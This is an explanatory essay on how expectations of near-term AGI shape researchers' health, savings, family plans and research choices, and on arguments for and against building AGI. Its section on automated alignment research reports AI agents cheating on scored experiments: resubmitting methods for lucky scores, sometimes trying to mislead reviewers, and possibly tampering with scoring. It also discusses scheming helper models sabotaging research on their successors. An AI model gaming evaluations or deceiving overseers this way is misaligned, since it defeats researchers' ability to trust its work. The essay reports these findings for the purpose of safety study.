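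A p(doom) is still useful for showing how seriously a person takes the danger. Hubinger's "greater than 10 per cent" means that he doesn't consider extinction a remote theoretical possibility, and colleagues can infer from it what kind of precautions he should favour. For many decisions, such as whether to require outside testing of new models, the difference between 2% and 20% matters little because either would be an intolerable risk in aviation or medicine. It matters more to someone deciding whether to give up the benefits of AI altogether. Hubinger gave the figure as his personal view, not as Anthropic's estimate.

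### Why experts disagree, and who is hopeful

Field found two loose groups in his survey. One sees AI as a controllable tool, and its members tend to think that AI will have no goals of its own, that people can turn it off and that others overstate the risk of catastrophe. The other expects AI to become an agent that people may not be able to control. But the groups overlap. Since 77% of respondents agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks and 43% thought those risks were overstated, at least a fifth must have agreed with both statements.

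The least worried respondents knew the least about AI safety. Of all respondents, 63% had never heard of instrumental convergence or knew only the name. Field concludes that better explanations of the basic concepts should come first. But people who already worry about AI have more reason to read about its dangers, so the worry may have come before the knowledge. The sample is also small, and only about 9% of respondents were safety researchers. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) reports interviews with 25 leading researchers from frontier AI companies and academia. They disagreed about the risks of recursive self-improvement, and unfamiliarity with the subject can't explain much of their disagreement.

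Field's "tool" group would also like AGI to arrive sooner, though only 27% of all his respondents thought that existing methods could produce it. Other people think AGI is close and are pleased. Ghaffary reports that executives at OpenAI and Nvidia celebrated the start of an "AGI era" in September 2026. An early date is good news for anyone who expects AI to remain a tool. Around 60 million people die each year, many from diseases that better medicine might cure, so each year of delay could also mean many preventable deaths.

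Many of the worried researchers share these hopes. Amodei, who gave the 25% in the table, predicted in *Machines of Loving Grace* that AI could fit the next fifty to a hundred years of progress in biology and medicine into five to ten. In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, 68% of respondents thought good outcomes from HLMI were more likely than bad ones, but nearly half of them still gave at least a 5% chance to outcomes as bad as extinction. In the later survey, 34% said a faster pace of progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic, and 34% said a slower one would.

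Researchers who expect HLMI sooner don't always fear it more. In 2023, respondents who had taken their first degree in Asia expected it about eleven years earlier than the others. Their median chance of an extremely good outcome was 15%, compared with 10% for those who had studied in North America. Both groups gave a median of 5% for an extremely bad outcome. But when asked specifically about extinction or disempowerment, those who had studied in Asia gave a median of 10%, compared with 5% for the North American group.

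## How does the expectation affect their health and their life plans?

Some people with these fears have become ill from the strain, and others have changed their plans for savings, children or study. Most of the evidence comes from news reports and personal accounts, which show what can happen better than how often it happens. There is also one small survey.

### Sick leave at the AI Security Institute

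The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) is a government body that tests frontier models, often before their release. On 22 September 2026 the Financial Times reported that several AISI staff had gone on sick leave because of stress. According to Babel's *FT*, a Ukrainian summary of the report, they were also receiving psychological help, and four other people told the newspaper that tight testing deadlines were affecting staff.

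A Russian account, Kommersant's *Сотрудники ИИ-компаний жалуются на стресс из-за психологического давления*, reports that competition pushes companies to release models quickly, which leaves testers less time to check each one. People still have to look for dangerous behaviour that automatic tests miss, so the institute can do less of this work when an experienced tester goes on leave. The remaining staff presumably then have more to do before the next deadline.

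The test results are also frightening. A former AISI employee told the Financial Times that specialists in cybersecurity and biochemistry were especially worried by the latest jump in AI models' abilities, including the ability to create viruses unlike any in nature. Another cause of stress is the belief that their work is the most important in the world. A former employee said that this can make an organisation's culture and management very stressful and at times toxic. The belief can lead managers to justify almost any deadline and make it hard for employees to go home.

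The Financial Times found stress and burnout at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind as well. Jacob Coxon, who had just resigned from Anthropic, told the BBC that people still working there were frightened too, according to The News International's *AI staff are 'genuinely frightened,' ex-Anthropic researcher says* (2026). He knew his colleagues, but the frightened ones were probably more likely than the calm ones to confide in him, because he was worried himself.

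The report of "several" people on sick leave is hard to interpret without knowing how many people AISI employs and how many would be off with stress in a normal year. It is better evidence of what staff think is making them ill than of whether they are ill more often than people in other demanding jobs.

### When the date moves closer

Some people outside the labs have reacted badly to a change in their own AGI timelines. One person, whose timeline shortened by about twenty years within a few months, wrote online that it was like a terminal diagnosis, except that the outcome was uncertain and few other people shared the distress. Counselling and antidepressants helped. Another, who had already been sleeping badly, got much worse for several months and compared the risk to a cancer that everyone in the world has but almost nobody will take seriously.

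Several of these writers say the worst period passed. One father was mostly back to his usual mood, with small flashes of sadness every day. Another person spent a few weeks in a daze, then noticed that dying in twenty years, instead of the fifty he had expected, still felt very far off. Many of these accounts date from around the release of GPT-4 in 2023, and someone who now expects superintelligence within a year or two can't take comfort in having twenty years left.

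### A small survey

The closest thing to a measurement is a survey by the team of Spencer Greenberg, who runs the self-improvement website ClearerThinking. He discussed it in *Spencer Greenberg on staying sane while trying to save the world* (Rodriguez, 2026), a podcast interview for 80,000 Hours, which advises people on careers that tackle large global problems. The survey covered people who work on such problems, including AI, other threats to human survival and animal welfare. Between about 60 and 110 people answered each question, and they were typically aged 25 to 45 with less than ten years in the field.

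| Difficulty connected with the work | Share who reported it |
|---|---|
| Switching off after work | 68% |
| Imposter syndrome (a secret fear of not being good enough) | 60% |
| Burnout | 59% |
| Guilt | 56% |
| Anxiety or worry | 54% |
| Loneliness or isolation | 32% |
| Depression or hopelessness | 29% |
| Difficulties in relationships | 28% |
| Fear of death, their own or other people's | 22% |

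The median respondent chose six difficulties from the full list. 52% said such problems hurt their productivity at least moderately, and 45% had considered cutting back or leaving. But very few seemed to have a clinical anxiety or depressive disorder. Greenberg describes people who can still do their jobs but find them psychologically hard.

Fear of death ranks last in the table, well below problems that people in other demanding jobs might also report. The ranking may understate fear of extinction, because some respondents may have counted it as anxiety. Some respondents also work on farm animals, which gives them no particular reason to expect an early death.

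With so few answers, the margin of error would be about 9 to 13 percentage points either way even if the sample were random. It wasn't random, and if people with burnout were twice as likely to respond as people without it, a true rate of 42% would show up as 59%. The survey would also have missed anyone who had already left because of the strain, which biases the results downward.

A few respondents said the work had improved their mental health, and complained that the survey had no option for that answer. They had felt hopeless before, and doing even something small about the problem was easier to bear than waiting.

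### Is it just overwork?

Long hours, insecure jobs and competition for status could cause much of this distress without any fear of AI. Young academics face all three and report similar distress. In a survey of 7,600 postdoctoral researchers by the journal Nature, 51% had considered leaving because of work-related mental health concerns. A study of 302 Australian doctoral students found that 42% often felt like imposters. Across nine studies of doctoral students, 24% had clinically significant symptoms of depression. The questions differ too much for exact comparison, but Greenberg's respondents don't seem unusually unhappy.

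Even if AI safety is well funded and academia isn't, the field can still offer few permanent jobs. Organisations devoted to AI safety had about 1,100 full-time staff, according to a 2025 estimate, while people who run training programmes expected 2,000 to 2,500 research fellowships in 2026. Many of these fellowships last only a few months, after which the fellow has to apply for something else. Of 647 people who had completed such fellowships, about a fifth had done more than one.

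Overwork can't explain everything, though. The person who compared the risk to a cancer that everyone has didn't work in AI and had no plans to, and the insomnia worsened after a change of forecast rather than a change of job. In *6 non-obvious mental health issues specific to AI safety*, Ivanov also reports patterns of distress that he considers highly specific to people in this field. He changed the details of each case to protect people's identities, so readers can't check the cases.

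Climate scientists are a useful comparison because they too study a threat that many people around them take less seriously. In 2021, Nature surveyed scientists who wrote a major United Nations climate report, and more than 60% of the 92 who replied said that worry about climate change caused them anxiety, grief or other distress. So studying a frightening subject can probably upset people even if they have secure jobs. That survey has the same weakness as Greenberg's, since distressed scientists may have been more likely to answer.

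Fear and overwork are also hard to separate because one leads to the other. One of Greenberg's respondents wrote that the need in the world is effectively unlimited, so that "'I did enough today' almost never arrives." To separate the two, a survey would need to compare people with similar hours and contracts but different AGI timelines. Surveying the same people again after a large shift in their forecasts would be even better.

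### The fear of becoming unnecessary

Some people who build AI worry less about dying than about having nothing useful left to do. Dario Amodei said of writing code, "It's like a part of my identity that I'm good at this," and was alarmed at the thought of AI systems that could do it much better (Fortune, 2026). The New Indian Express' *AI insiders warn of existential risks and human cost* reports a post by Hieu Pham, an engineer at OpenAI, who said he finally felt the existential threat of AI. He meant disruption, and asked what would be left for humans to do. Anthropic found similar worries in a study of its own staff.

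Better alignment would not ease this fear, because an AI that did exactly what people wanted would replace an engineer more completely than one that kept making mistakes. One reader replied to Pham that AI will replace tasks but not purpose, and that people have always adapted. People still enjoy chess decades after computers overtook them, but few chess players needed an employer to pay them to play. A programmer who loses both her income and the skill she is proudest of has more to adapt to.

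### Should they still save for retirement?

In *Are you living in accordance with your stated AI timelines?*, CyrilB (2025) asked people who say AI may soon kill everyone whether they live as if they believed it. Someone replied by asking what that would look like. Whether someone saves for retirement is one of the clearer signs, because saving makes sense only if they expect to be alive and to need the money.

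Nate Soares, whose book with Eliezer Yudkowsky predicts human extinction, told The Atlantic in August 2025 that he wasn't saving for retirement. When he announced he was leaving OpenAI, the safety researcher Steven Adler wrote that thinking about retirement savings made him wonder whether humanity would get that far. Others have written online that they opted out of a workplace pension or lowered their savings target from 70% of income to between 30% and 50%. The person who wrote of a terminal diagnosis still saves, but spends more freely and throws more parties.

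A small model shows how much difference a belief about AI should make. Suppose a woman has a fixed sum to divide between spending now and spending in retirement. Let s be the probability that she will need the money later. If she doesn't need it, that is either because she is dead or because AI has made everything she wants almost free. Suppose too that each doubling of her spending adds the same amount to her well-being (economists call this logarithmic utility), and that she has no other reason to prefer the present. If she saves a fraction x, her expected well-being is

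ln(1 − x) + s × ln(x)

Saving slightly more costs her 1/(1 − x) in well-being now and gives her an expected s/x later. She does best when the two are equal, which happens at

x = s / (1 + s)

| Probability of needing the money | Share to save |
|---|---|
| 100% | 50% |
| 90% | 47% |
| 80% | 44% |
| 50% | 33% |
| 30% | 23% |
| 10% | 9% |

Interest makes no difference here. With a higher return, each dollar she saves buys more, but she also needs to save fewer dollars, and with logarithmic utility the two effects cancel out.

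Even a 10% risk of extinction before retirement, with no chance of abundance, therefore lowers the share saved only from 50% to 47%. Someone who put the risk at 70%, the highest estimate reported earlier for a lab employee, should still save 23%. The person who cut a savings target from 70% to between 30% and 50% apparently valued later spending more than in this model. If we adjust the model to give 70% when the money is certain to be needed, the cut implies only an 18–43% chance of needing it. Yet this person reported only a "nontrivial" belief in transformative AI within ten years.

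In the model, nobody should stop saving unless s is zero, because reaching old age with no money would be unbearable. To stop, Soares would need to be almost certain of doom or have some other reason. The prospect of abundance could be one, since a person who gives extinction a 30% chance and abundance 60% needs the money in only 10% of futures and should save 9%. Other income could be another. If we ignore interest and a pension will be worth a fifth of the sum the woman has to divide, she should stop saving once s falls to 20%.

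Expecting AGI can also be a reason to save more, because people who lose their wages to it may have to live on what they own. Anyone who fears that outcome more than extinction has reason to want a larger pension, preferably one that includes some shares in AI companies.

People with short timelines lose little by using a Roth retirement account if they save at all. These US accounts hold money that has already been taxed, and people can withdraw their own contributions at any time without a penalty. Peace of mind is another reason to save. One person considered giving up a plan to earn money and retire early, but found the idea of having no savings more worrying than keeping to the plan. However, the plan includes work on AI safety after retirement, which is of little use if AGI comes first.

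### Children and study

The savings model doesn't help a couple decide whether to have a child, because they can't scale that decision down slightly to account for a 30% risk. One father put plans for a second child on hold in 2020, when his timeline became much shorter, although he and his wife both badly wanted one. He was also spending two thirds of his time in San Francisco for his career while his wife and child lived in Boston. He wrote that he would probably have been looking to settle in Boston if he had still had the thirty-year timeline he held in 2019.

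Waiting has a drawback whichever forecast is right. If AGI comes late or goes well, the couple may be too old by then to have the child they wanted. If it comes soon and goes badly, they will have missed the years they could have had with the child. But a parent may reasonably not want to have a child if she thinks there is a large chance the world will end, and a formula for dividing money can't show that she is wrong.

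For others the conflict is mainly about time. Luisa Rodriguez, who interviewed Greenberg, had wanted to be a mother but also felt that a good person would work 80 hours a week on the world's problems. Therapists who treat people in the field told her that many patients struggle with this choice, because the next few years might be the most important of their careers. She had a child, and says she had to grieve for the part of herself that wanted only to work. It also helped her to admit that working a few extra hours each week would not save the world.

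Students have a similar problem, because the benefits of a degree come years later. One student who left MIT told Forbes in 2025 that she had worried AGI might kill her before she graduated. If AGI is three years away, a four-year course is a poor way to prepare for it. But some people in the field think that years spent on training or building an organisation can make a person's later work ten times as valuable. If that were true, those years would be worthwhile even with a 50% chance that AGI arrived first, because the expected value of the later work would still be five times as high. The tenfold figure is a guess, and most degrees surely add less. If training only doubled the value of later work, the same 50% chance would make training first and starting work immediately equally good.

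Fear for the world can also lead people to leave AI work. Mrinank Sharma, who led a safeguards research team at Anthropic, resigned with a letter warning that "the world is in peril". He planned to explore a degree in poetry.

### What helps

Greenberg warns that a standard method from cognitive behavioural therapy, listing the evidence for and against a fear, works badly for fears about AI. It helps a patient who fears that a friend has stopped liking her, but someone who works on AI risk has usually gone through the evidence already and still thinks the danger is real.

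He suggests asking what the fear is for. The psychologist David Burns has patients imagine a dial that sets how strongly they feel an emotion, and asks where they would turn it. Rodriguez had told Greenberg that constant fear seemed proportionate to the danger, but when asked to imagine the dial, she said she would turn her fear down a long way, though not to zero. Patients sometimes resist treatment because they think the therapist wants them to feel no fear at all. With the dial, they can choose to keep as much as they find useful.

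Much of the advice concerns news. Greenberg thinks that checking every new model release can keep a person's fear going, though she may believe she is facing it. He has a friend who is afraid of flying and flies regularly, but only after studying the weather forecast, so the friend learns only that flying is safe for people who keep checking the weather. Greenberg subscribes to a service that sends him one news story a day. An AI researcher needs more than that, but could still choose a few reliable sources and ignore the rest.

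Greenberg argues that people who feel sure humanity is doomed are overconfident. Rodriguez finds it helpful to concentrate on the futures in which her work could make a difference, since she can do nothing about the others. Both recommend acceptance without giving up. Greenberg compares this to the attitude of a patient who is probably dying, and who admits that she may die but still does everything that might improve her chances.

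When Greenberg's team asked what had helped most, therapy, medication and talking to friends and family stood out among the people who had tried them. Nobody compared these respondents with similar people who had done nothing, so some might have recovered anyway. Greenberg also has a commercial interest in self-help, since his book on the subject came out on the day of the interview. Still, most of his advice costs little to follow and is unlikely to do harm.

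Friends who don't share the fear can still help by talking about how the work feels rather than whether the forecast is right. Many respondents also urged newcomers to keep up relationships outside the field. Greenberg, who lives in New York, has been shocked on some visits to the San Francisco area that people could not get through a single conversation, even at a party, without talking about AI.

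## How does it change what safety researchers work on?

Safety research can help only if researchers finish it before someone builds the system it is meant to make safe. People who expect AGI within a few years have therefore moved toward work that produces results quickly. Some have given up theory for methods that work on current models, and others have left technical research for policy. Labs are also testing whether AI can do safety research, in case people can't finish it in time.

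### Fast and slow projects

Suppose a researcher has to choose between two projects. The fast one, perhaps a better way to monitor current models, is worth 1 if AGI comes soon. It is worth only 0.5 if AGI comes late, because much of it will be out of date by then. The slow one, perhaps a theory of how trained networks behave in new situations, is worth 0 if AGI comes first and 2 if there is time to finish it. If p is the probability that AGI comes soon, the expected values are

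fast = p + 0.5 × (1 − p)

slow = 2 × (1 − p)

The two projects are worth the same when p is 60%, and the fast one is worth more only above that. At 50%, the slow project is worth 1 and the fast one 0.75, so a researcher who thinks AGI has an even chance of coming soon can still choose the slow project.

The payoffs are guesses, and changing them moves the threshold. If a half-finished theory would still be worth 0.4 when AGI arrives, the fast project is the better choice only when p is above 71%. If the half-finished theory would be worth nothing and the fast project only 0.2 instead of 1, p has to be above 88%. Two researchers with the same timeline can therefore reasonably choose different projects.

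A field can do both kinds of work, and the first ten people on a problem usually achieve more than the next ten. If the value of each kind of work grows with the square root of the number of people doing it, an even split is best when p is 60%. When p is 80%, about a sixth of the field should still do slow work.

### Methods for the models that exist

Google DeepMind has made this trade-off openly. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) describe the company's plan for preventing severe harm from AGI. They find it plausible that developers will build powerful AI by 2030, so they want an "anytime" approach, one that a lab could put into practice quickly whenever necessary. They mostly chose methods that fit into how labs already train models. They write that other approaches might offer stronger theoretical guarantees but may not be ready in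 time.

The plan covers AI that matches the top 1% of skilled adults at a wide range of non-physical tasks, and leaves new risks from superintelligence for later. Postponing those risks is reasonable only if AI improves in steps small enough for researchers to test their methods on one generation before the next arrives. Shah and colleagues assume that abilities won't jump far ahead of the computing power and research effort behind them, but not that each step will take long. If AI research sped up sharply, a lab might have very little time between steps, which is one reason they expect AI to take on more of the safety work.

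Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, considered a tighter deadline in *What's the short timeline plan?* (2025). He imagined a lab that expected to build AGI by 2027 and would accept a delay of no more than three months. He assumed that safety research would produce no major breakthroughs by then, only better versions of existing tools. He argued that, at a minimum, the lab must stop anyone from stealing its models and make sure that the first AI to speed up safety research substantially isn't successfully scheming, meaning secretly working against its developers.

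Hobbhahn wanted fundamental research to continue but gave it a lower priority, because solving the fundamentals first was "too risky of a bet". He also suggested that researchers with little time might do almost nothing but conceptual work, writing a hundred project proposals for AI to carry out later. He hadn't thought this through, but it is a reminder that short timelines don't always favour experiments. If AI will soon run experiments cheaply, good ideas about which ones to run could become the bottleneck.

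Hobbhahn called his post low-effort and asked for better plans. *Orienting to 3 year AGI timelines* also assumes a median date of 2027 for AGI. Its author, who had taken part in several war games about an early AGI, lists conditions for humanity's survival that nobody had met and actions the author considered "robustly good".

### Careers and training

In April 2025, the careers organisation 80,000 Hours decided to focus on helping people make the transition to AGI go well. It had ranked AI as the most pressing problem since 2016 but also researched many others. Its *We're shifting our strategic approach to focus more on AGI* (2025) explains that AGI might come soon, that few people were working on its risks, and that there was still time to influence it before laws and norms were in place.

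As part of this decision, 80,000 Hours planned to do little or no new research on careers outside AI, though it would keep its old articles online and continue to list some other jobs. It acknowledged that it was "taking a bet" and suggested that others might start careers services for fields such as nuclear security. According to a newcomer's post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *80000 Hours pivots to AI and how EA should handle community*, roughly 80% of 80,000 Hours' new content would be about AGI. The newcomer thought the change might be justified but disliked how little say the community had in it.

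80,000 Hours first wrote that companies could plausibly develop AGI by 2030. After January 2026 it changed this to "within the next decade". In a footnote, it says AGI is now more likely to arrive between 2030 and 2035 than before 2030, and it gives neither period more than a 50% chance. In the example above, "soon" means before the slow project would finish. On these figures, a slow project that finishes by 2030 is still the better choice, because p is below 50%. For one that finishes in 2035, p could be well above 60%. The later date makes projects of three or four years look much better, though it doesn't undo the case for hurrying.

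A doctorate takes years, so someone who expects AGI before finishing one has good reason to look for a research job or a short fellowship instead. But doctoral students publish along the way, and a student who produces something useful in her second year loses much less if AGI comes early. 80,000 Hours advises people to check whether their plans fit when they expect AGI to arrive, but doesn't think everyone should work on AI. The risk for the field is that people who train for only a few months will mostly learn the methods that labs use now.

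### From technical work to policy

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley was known for theoretical work on alignment, but in its 2024 strategy update it judged it very unlikely that alignment research would progress fast enough to prevent human extinction. Since 2023, MIRI has instead tried to make major governments more likely to agree to halt progress toward smarter-than-human AI. In its *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024), MIRI said it had become somewhat more hopeful about such an agreement, which would have to last "a very long time".

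MIRI is trying to lower p, the chance of an early AGI in the earlier example. If a policy campaign cut p from 70% to 50%, the expected value of the slow project would rise from 0.6 to 1. A researcher working on slow theory therefore has reason to want others to campaign for a halt, and vice versa.

This policy work is partly technical. According to MIRI (2025), its Technical Governance Team has studied whether outsiders could monitor the computing power that frontier AI needs. Four members of the team have also drafted a treaty. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, proposes to halt dangerous advances while letting people keep the safe AI applications they already have. Keeping those applications would reduce what people lose from a halt, but if AGI turned out to be far away, the world would still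 have given up better tools for medicine and other work in return for little extra safety.

Some donors have backed the change of direction. MIRI fell short of its $6 million target for 2025, even though 350 donors gave, more than half of them new. MIRI's *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026) reports that one donor then offered $2.9 million to make up the shortfall and that Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, gave $10 million.

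Forecasters have also become involved in policy. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* presents a year-by-year description of how the world could handle AI well through 2040, with more than a dozen supplements on the details. Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on it, wants it to be a minimum standard, so that voters can ask whether a politician's proposal would lead to anything as good.

The forecasts of November 2026 made these proposals more urgent. Lifland and colleagues called for a pause or substantial pacing, ideally an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement. They argue that companies are not on track to align a superhuman AI researcher (SAR), and that China could probably steal the training recipe for one. According to Mowshowitz, Paul Christiano also wants a pause until alignment and security are much better. Mowshowitz has seen no plan that would make superintelligence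 likely to go well if someone built it in 2027.

Governments may refuse to act, as Hobbhahn's plan assumed. One reader of *What's the short timeline plan?* proposed preparing in case governments suddenly change their minds, as the US government did about security after 11 September 2001. The preparation would include demonstrations of dangerous abilities, well-rehearsed briefings for senior officials and draft rules that a government could adopt in a crisis. This work would cost little compared with a large research programme and could still be useful if AGI came late.

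### Can AI do the safety research?

If AI speeds up AI development, human safety researchers will fall behind unless AI speeds up their work too. Hobbhahn hoped that a lab could use its first very capable model to do a hundred years of human safety research in less than one. In the usual plan, as *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) describes it, people first confirm that one AI isn't scheming. That AI then helps them study a slightly more capable successor, which helps with the next, and people hand over more of the research as the models improve.

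In August, Chen, Wen and Kirchner tested a small part of this plan in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026). They had agents running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 try to fix ten problems in small open models, including deception, power seeking, inventing claims that a source doesn't support, and sycophancy (agreeing with a user's false beliefs).

Five agents worked on each problem in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read a survey of earlier research, proposed a training method and described it in a short paper before seeing any results. A monitor, also running on Opus 4.8, checked the code. The agent then trained the small model for about half an hour on one chip, and a separate evaluator scored it. Agents could build on one another's results, but the rules forbade them to train on test questions or copy answers from a stronger model.

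For each benchmark, Chen and colleagues measured how much of the possible improvement a method achieved:

share of gap closed = (new score − old score) / (perfect score − old score)

The agents tried to maximise the geometric mean of this share over three to five benchmarks, so they couldn't succeed by improving on only one. With two benchmarks, closing 40% of one gap and 10% of the other gives a score of 20%, while closing 80% of one and none of the other gives zero. Chen and colleagues also rejected methods that clearly harmed a model's general knowledge, mathematics or ability to follow instructions.

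The agents made progress on all ten problems. The top method beat the original model every time on a benchmark the agents never saw. The methods also worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger, and they reduced almost every problem in simulated conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour.

For comparison, 28 human researchers proposed methods for seven of the problems. Each had worked on technical AI safety for at least a year and had written a paper on one of the ten problems. They each had up to eight hours to develop an idea. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven problems, after 6.4 hours on average. On three of the seven, no human idea scored above zero without harming the model's general abilities. However, the researchers could not test and revise their ideas, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts and so probably benefited from some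 luck. Chen and colleagues do not treat this as a direct comparison.

The low cost is more impressive. Each agent used about $4 of model time an hour, so five agents running for 48 hours cost about $960, not counting the chips. The researchers received $150 an hour, so eight hours of one person's time cost $1,200.

Agents that started from a human idea did about as well as agents that chose their own direction. This is some evidence against Hobbhahn's suggestion that people should write proposals for AI to carry out, at least for problems like these. Human ideas may still have mattered, because every agent had read the human literature. On sycophancy, 98% of the proposed methods built on an approach that people published in 2023. When Chen and colleagues removed the literature review, the agents closed 21% of the gap instead of 29%, although the researchers ran each version only once.

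Another test came closer to the chain that labs would need. Claude Sonnet 5 had 60 hours to improve an early version of Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. The improved model scored 65% on an automated audit, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. But Sonnet 5 was aiming for a high score on that same audit, which covered only the ten problems, and the early version had already received some alignment training.

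Chen and colleagues also found that agents cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts. Usually the agent resubmitted an unchanged method to try for a lucky score, but in eight cases it tried to mislead the reviewer. None of these attempts became a reported result. The true number could be higher, since Opus 4.8 both did the research and made the final decision on suspected cases, and a model may miss tricks it would use itself. Chen and colleagues say their agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection, and that an agent that tried harder might tamper with the scoring.

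### Trusting the helper

A scheming AI could sabotage research on its successor, so researchers need to know that the first AI they use as a helper is trustworthy before they rely on its work. This seems circular, because they want its help to make AI trustworthy. The usual answer is that the first helper can be weak enough for people to check with existing methods. That helps only if a model this weak can still do useful research.

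Bowkis and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute argue that the plan could fail even if no AI were scheming. Some research tasks, such as proving a theorem, have clear answers. Others require judgement that people are bad at, such as deciding whether a model that behaves well in a staged test would also behave well with real power. It would be unsafe to find out by giving a possibly dangerous system that power. If developers train an AI to produce research that people approve of, its remaining mistakes will tend to be the ones reviewers miss.

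Some of those mistakes may be unlike any a person would make. For example, an agent might put a test for scheming in a file called "scheming_test.py", and the name could reveal the test's purpose to the model being tested.

A lab also has to combine many pieces of evidence into one decision about whether a model is safe. Suppose it starts with even odds that a new model is scheming, then receives ten papers, each reporting a result four times as likely if the model is honest as if it is scheming. If the papers are independent, the odds against scheming become 4¹⁰ to 1, or about a million to one. But suppose all ten depend on the same theory of how models behave, and there is still a 10% chance that the theory is wrong and the papers are not evidence either way. The chance of scheming is then about 5%. Papers by copies of the same AI are especially likely to share an assumption like this.

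Scientists in other fields usually discover such errors eventually. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light travelled through an invisible "aether", until experiments and a better theory changed their minds. But a lab that wrongly concluded that a superintelligence was safe might not get the chance to correct its mistake.

Bowkis and colleagues see two possible solutions. Developers could train an AI on research tasks that people can check and hope that its good judgement carries over to tasks they can't check. Or they could break a hard judgement into smaller questions, perhaps by having two AIs debate it in front of a human judge. Neither method is ready, because nobody can yet predict when good judgement will carry over, and existing debate methods don't handle pieces of evidence that share hidden assumptions. Bowkis and colleagues suggest practising on finished research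 projects whose results the AI hasn't seen.

The experiment and this criticism are fairly compatible. Chen and colleagues chose problems that already had benchmarks partly because automating work on them is safer. They warn that agents have nothing to aim for when a failure is new or too rare to have a test. Labs have good reason to use AI now on problems they can measure, but a high score on known problems is weak evidence that a much more capable model is safe.

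### The case for slow work

Long timelines are still possible. If HLMI arrived in 2042, the 50% date in the latest AI Impacts survey, researchers would have time for several slow projects in a row. Anyone who finds the November 2026 forecasts more convincing should give slow work a smaller share, but the square-root example shows why that share shouldn't be zero.

Automated research also depends on slow work. The agents in the August experiment used benchmarks and methods that people had spent years developing. To trust AI with harder questions, researchers need to understand how a model's training carries over to new situations, and that takes slow, theoretical research. If every safety researcher worked on fixes for the latest model, no one would be left to do that research. The field would also be badly prepared if AGI required a new design, as Yann LeCun expects.

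Mowshowitz, who considers superintelligence in 2027 a realistic possibility, warns that a plan is also bad if it assumes the crucial events will happen that year and has no fallback. A researcher who gives up her training and exhausts herself for a 2027 deadline may have little left to contribute in 2032. An organisation that has told politicians to expect AGI in 2027 will find it harder to get their attention in 2029, even if the danger is greater by then. Researchers can limit the damage by choosing slow projects that produce something usable each year.

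### Present harms

Critics such as Zeynep Tufekci think talk of extinction draws attention away from the harm AI is already doing. Research time is limited, so this must be true to some extent. Shah and colleagues say they left out less severe risks even though those also matter. The change at 80,000 Hours also clearly moved effort toward AGI, but the fields it named as losing attention were mostly other causes, such as nuclear security, rather than present harms from AI.

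The evidence is weaker that fear of extinction makes researchers care less about other harms. In the AI Impacts surveys, false information remained the most common worry even as the median estimate of extinction risk rose. But researchers can worry about both and work on only one, so these answers don't show where research time and money went.

Much of the work also serves both purposes. Of the ten problems in the August experiment, at least four already affect ordinary users: sycophancy, invented claims, social bias and privacy violations. A method that makes a model more honest is useful whether or not AGI is near. The overlap is much smaller when the harm comes from an AI that does what its owner wants, such as a chatbot that a company designed to keep lonely people talking. Alignment research could even make such a product more effective. Reducing that harm would instead take rules for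 companies and studies of users.

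## Why do people who fear AGI build it, and what makes some of them leave or protest?

Many people who build AI say they do it because of the danger. They expect somebody to build AGI whether or not they do, and they think the result will depend on who builds it and how. Critics reply that every lab founded on this reasoning gives other labs a reason to hurry.

### The case for building it

Dario Amodei makes the case for building AI despite its risks at length in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). He was unsure at first whether to work on AI at all, but came to think that the risk depends on what developers do. A developer's safeguards affect whether a model can help someone make a biological weapon. The risk of people losing control of a model depends on how carefully the developer trains and inspects it, and on whether the developer will hold it back if something looks wrong.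 Amodei also argues that several companies and countries can build powerful AI, so a careful person who stays out doesn't prevent its development and loses any say in how it happens.

Amodei also thinks one careful company can improve the others, which he calls a "Race to the Top". Rivals can copy the safety techniques it publishes, and competition for staff pushes them to copy its practices. When a recruit chooses Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks the recruit to tell the companies they turned down. He says those companies nearly always become more interested in the practice after a few such messages.

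He denies that this means rushing to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI. But he makes a similar argument about governments, rejecting a halt partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build AI first.

Safety research is another reason to be at the frontier, since some dangerous behaviour appears only in capable models. In his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei compares safety work on the models of 2023 to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. This is a good argument for giving safety researchers access to frontier models, but a weaker one for founding another company to build them. The UK's AI Security Institute tests such models without training any, though its staff can't change how a lab trains its next model.

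The medical benefits Amodei expects would be a reason to build AGI even if he had no rivals. He feels the urgency personally because his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later.

### The case against

Amodei writes that the Race to the Top works best for the leading company, but he concedes to critics that being ahead also speeds up the field. Mowshowitz argues in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic is therefore running two races, one toward better safety practices and one toward superintelligence, and drawing other companies into both. He considers even Anthropic's practices "woefully inadequate", so he thinks the improvement in safety practices doesn't justify speeding up the race to superintelligence. He also points out that, by Amodei's own account, a company can set a good example from second place.

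A better model speeds up rivals partly by giving them something to copy. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese labs are six or seven months behind American ones, and would be about twice as far behind, 13 or 14 months, if they had no American work to follow. They can train on the outputs of American models, reuse methods that American labs have shown to work, and sometimes steal secrets. American labs then cite Chinese competition as a reason not to stop.

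In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees with Amodei that commercial incentives can drive a race to the bottom. But he notes that Anthropic was winning that race and preparing to sell shares to the public, and he objects to letting the industry police itself. Even a sincere executive in that position has a strong financial reason to find the case for building convincing.

Agreement inside the labs is also weak evidence that the case is right, because people who reject it mostly don't apply to work there, and some who change their minds leave.

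### A race between two labs

Suppose two labs are close to AGI and each can either race or slow down. The table shows one lab's estimates of the chance of catastrophe.

| | Rival slows | Rival races |
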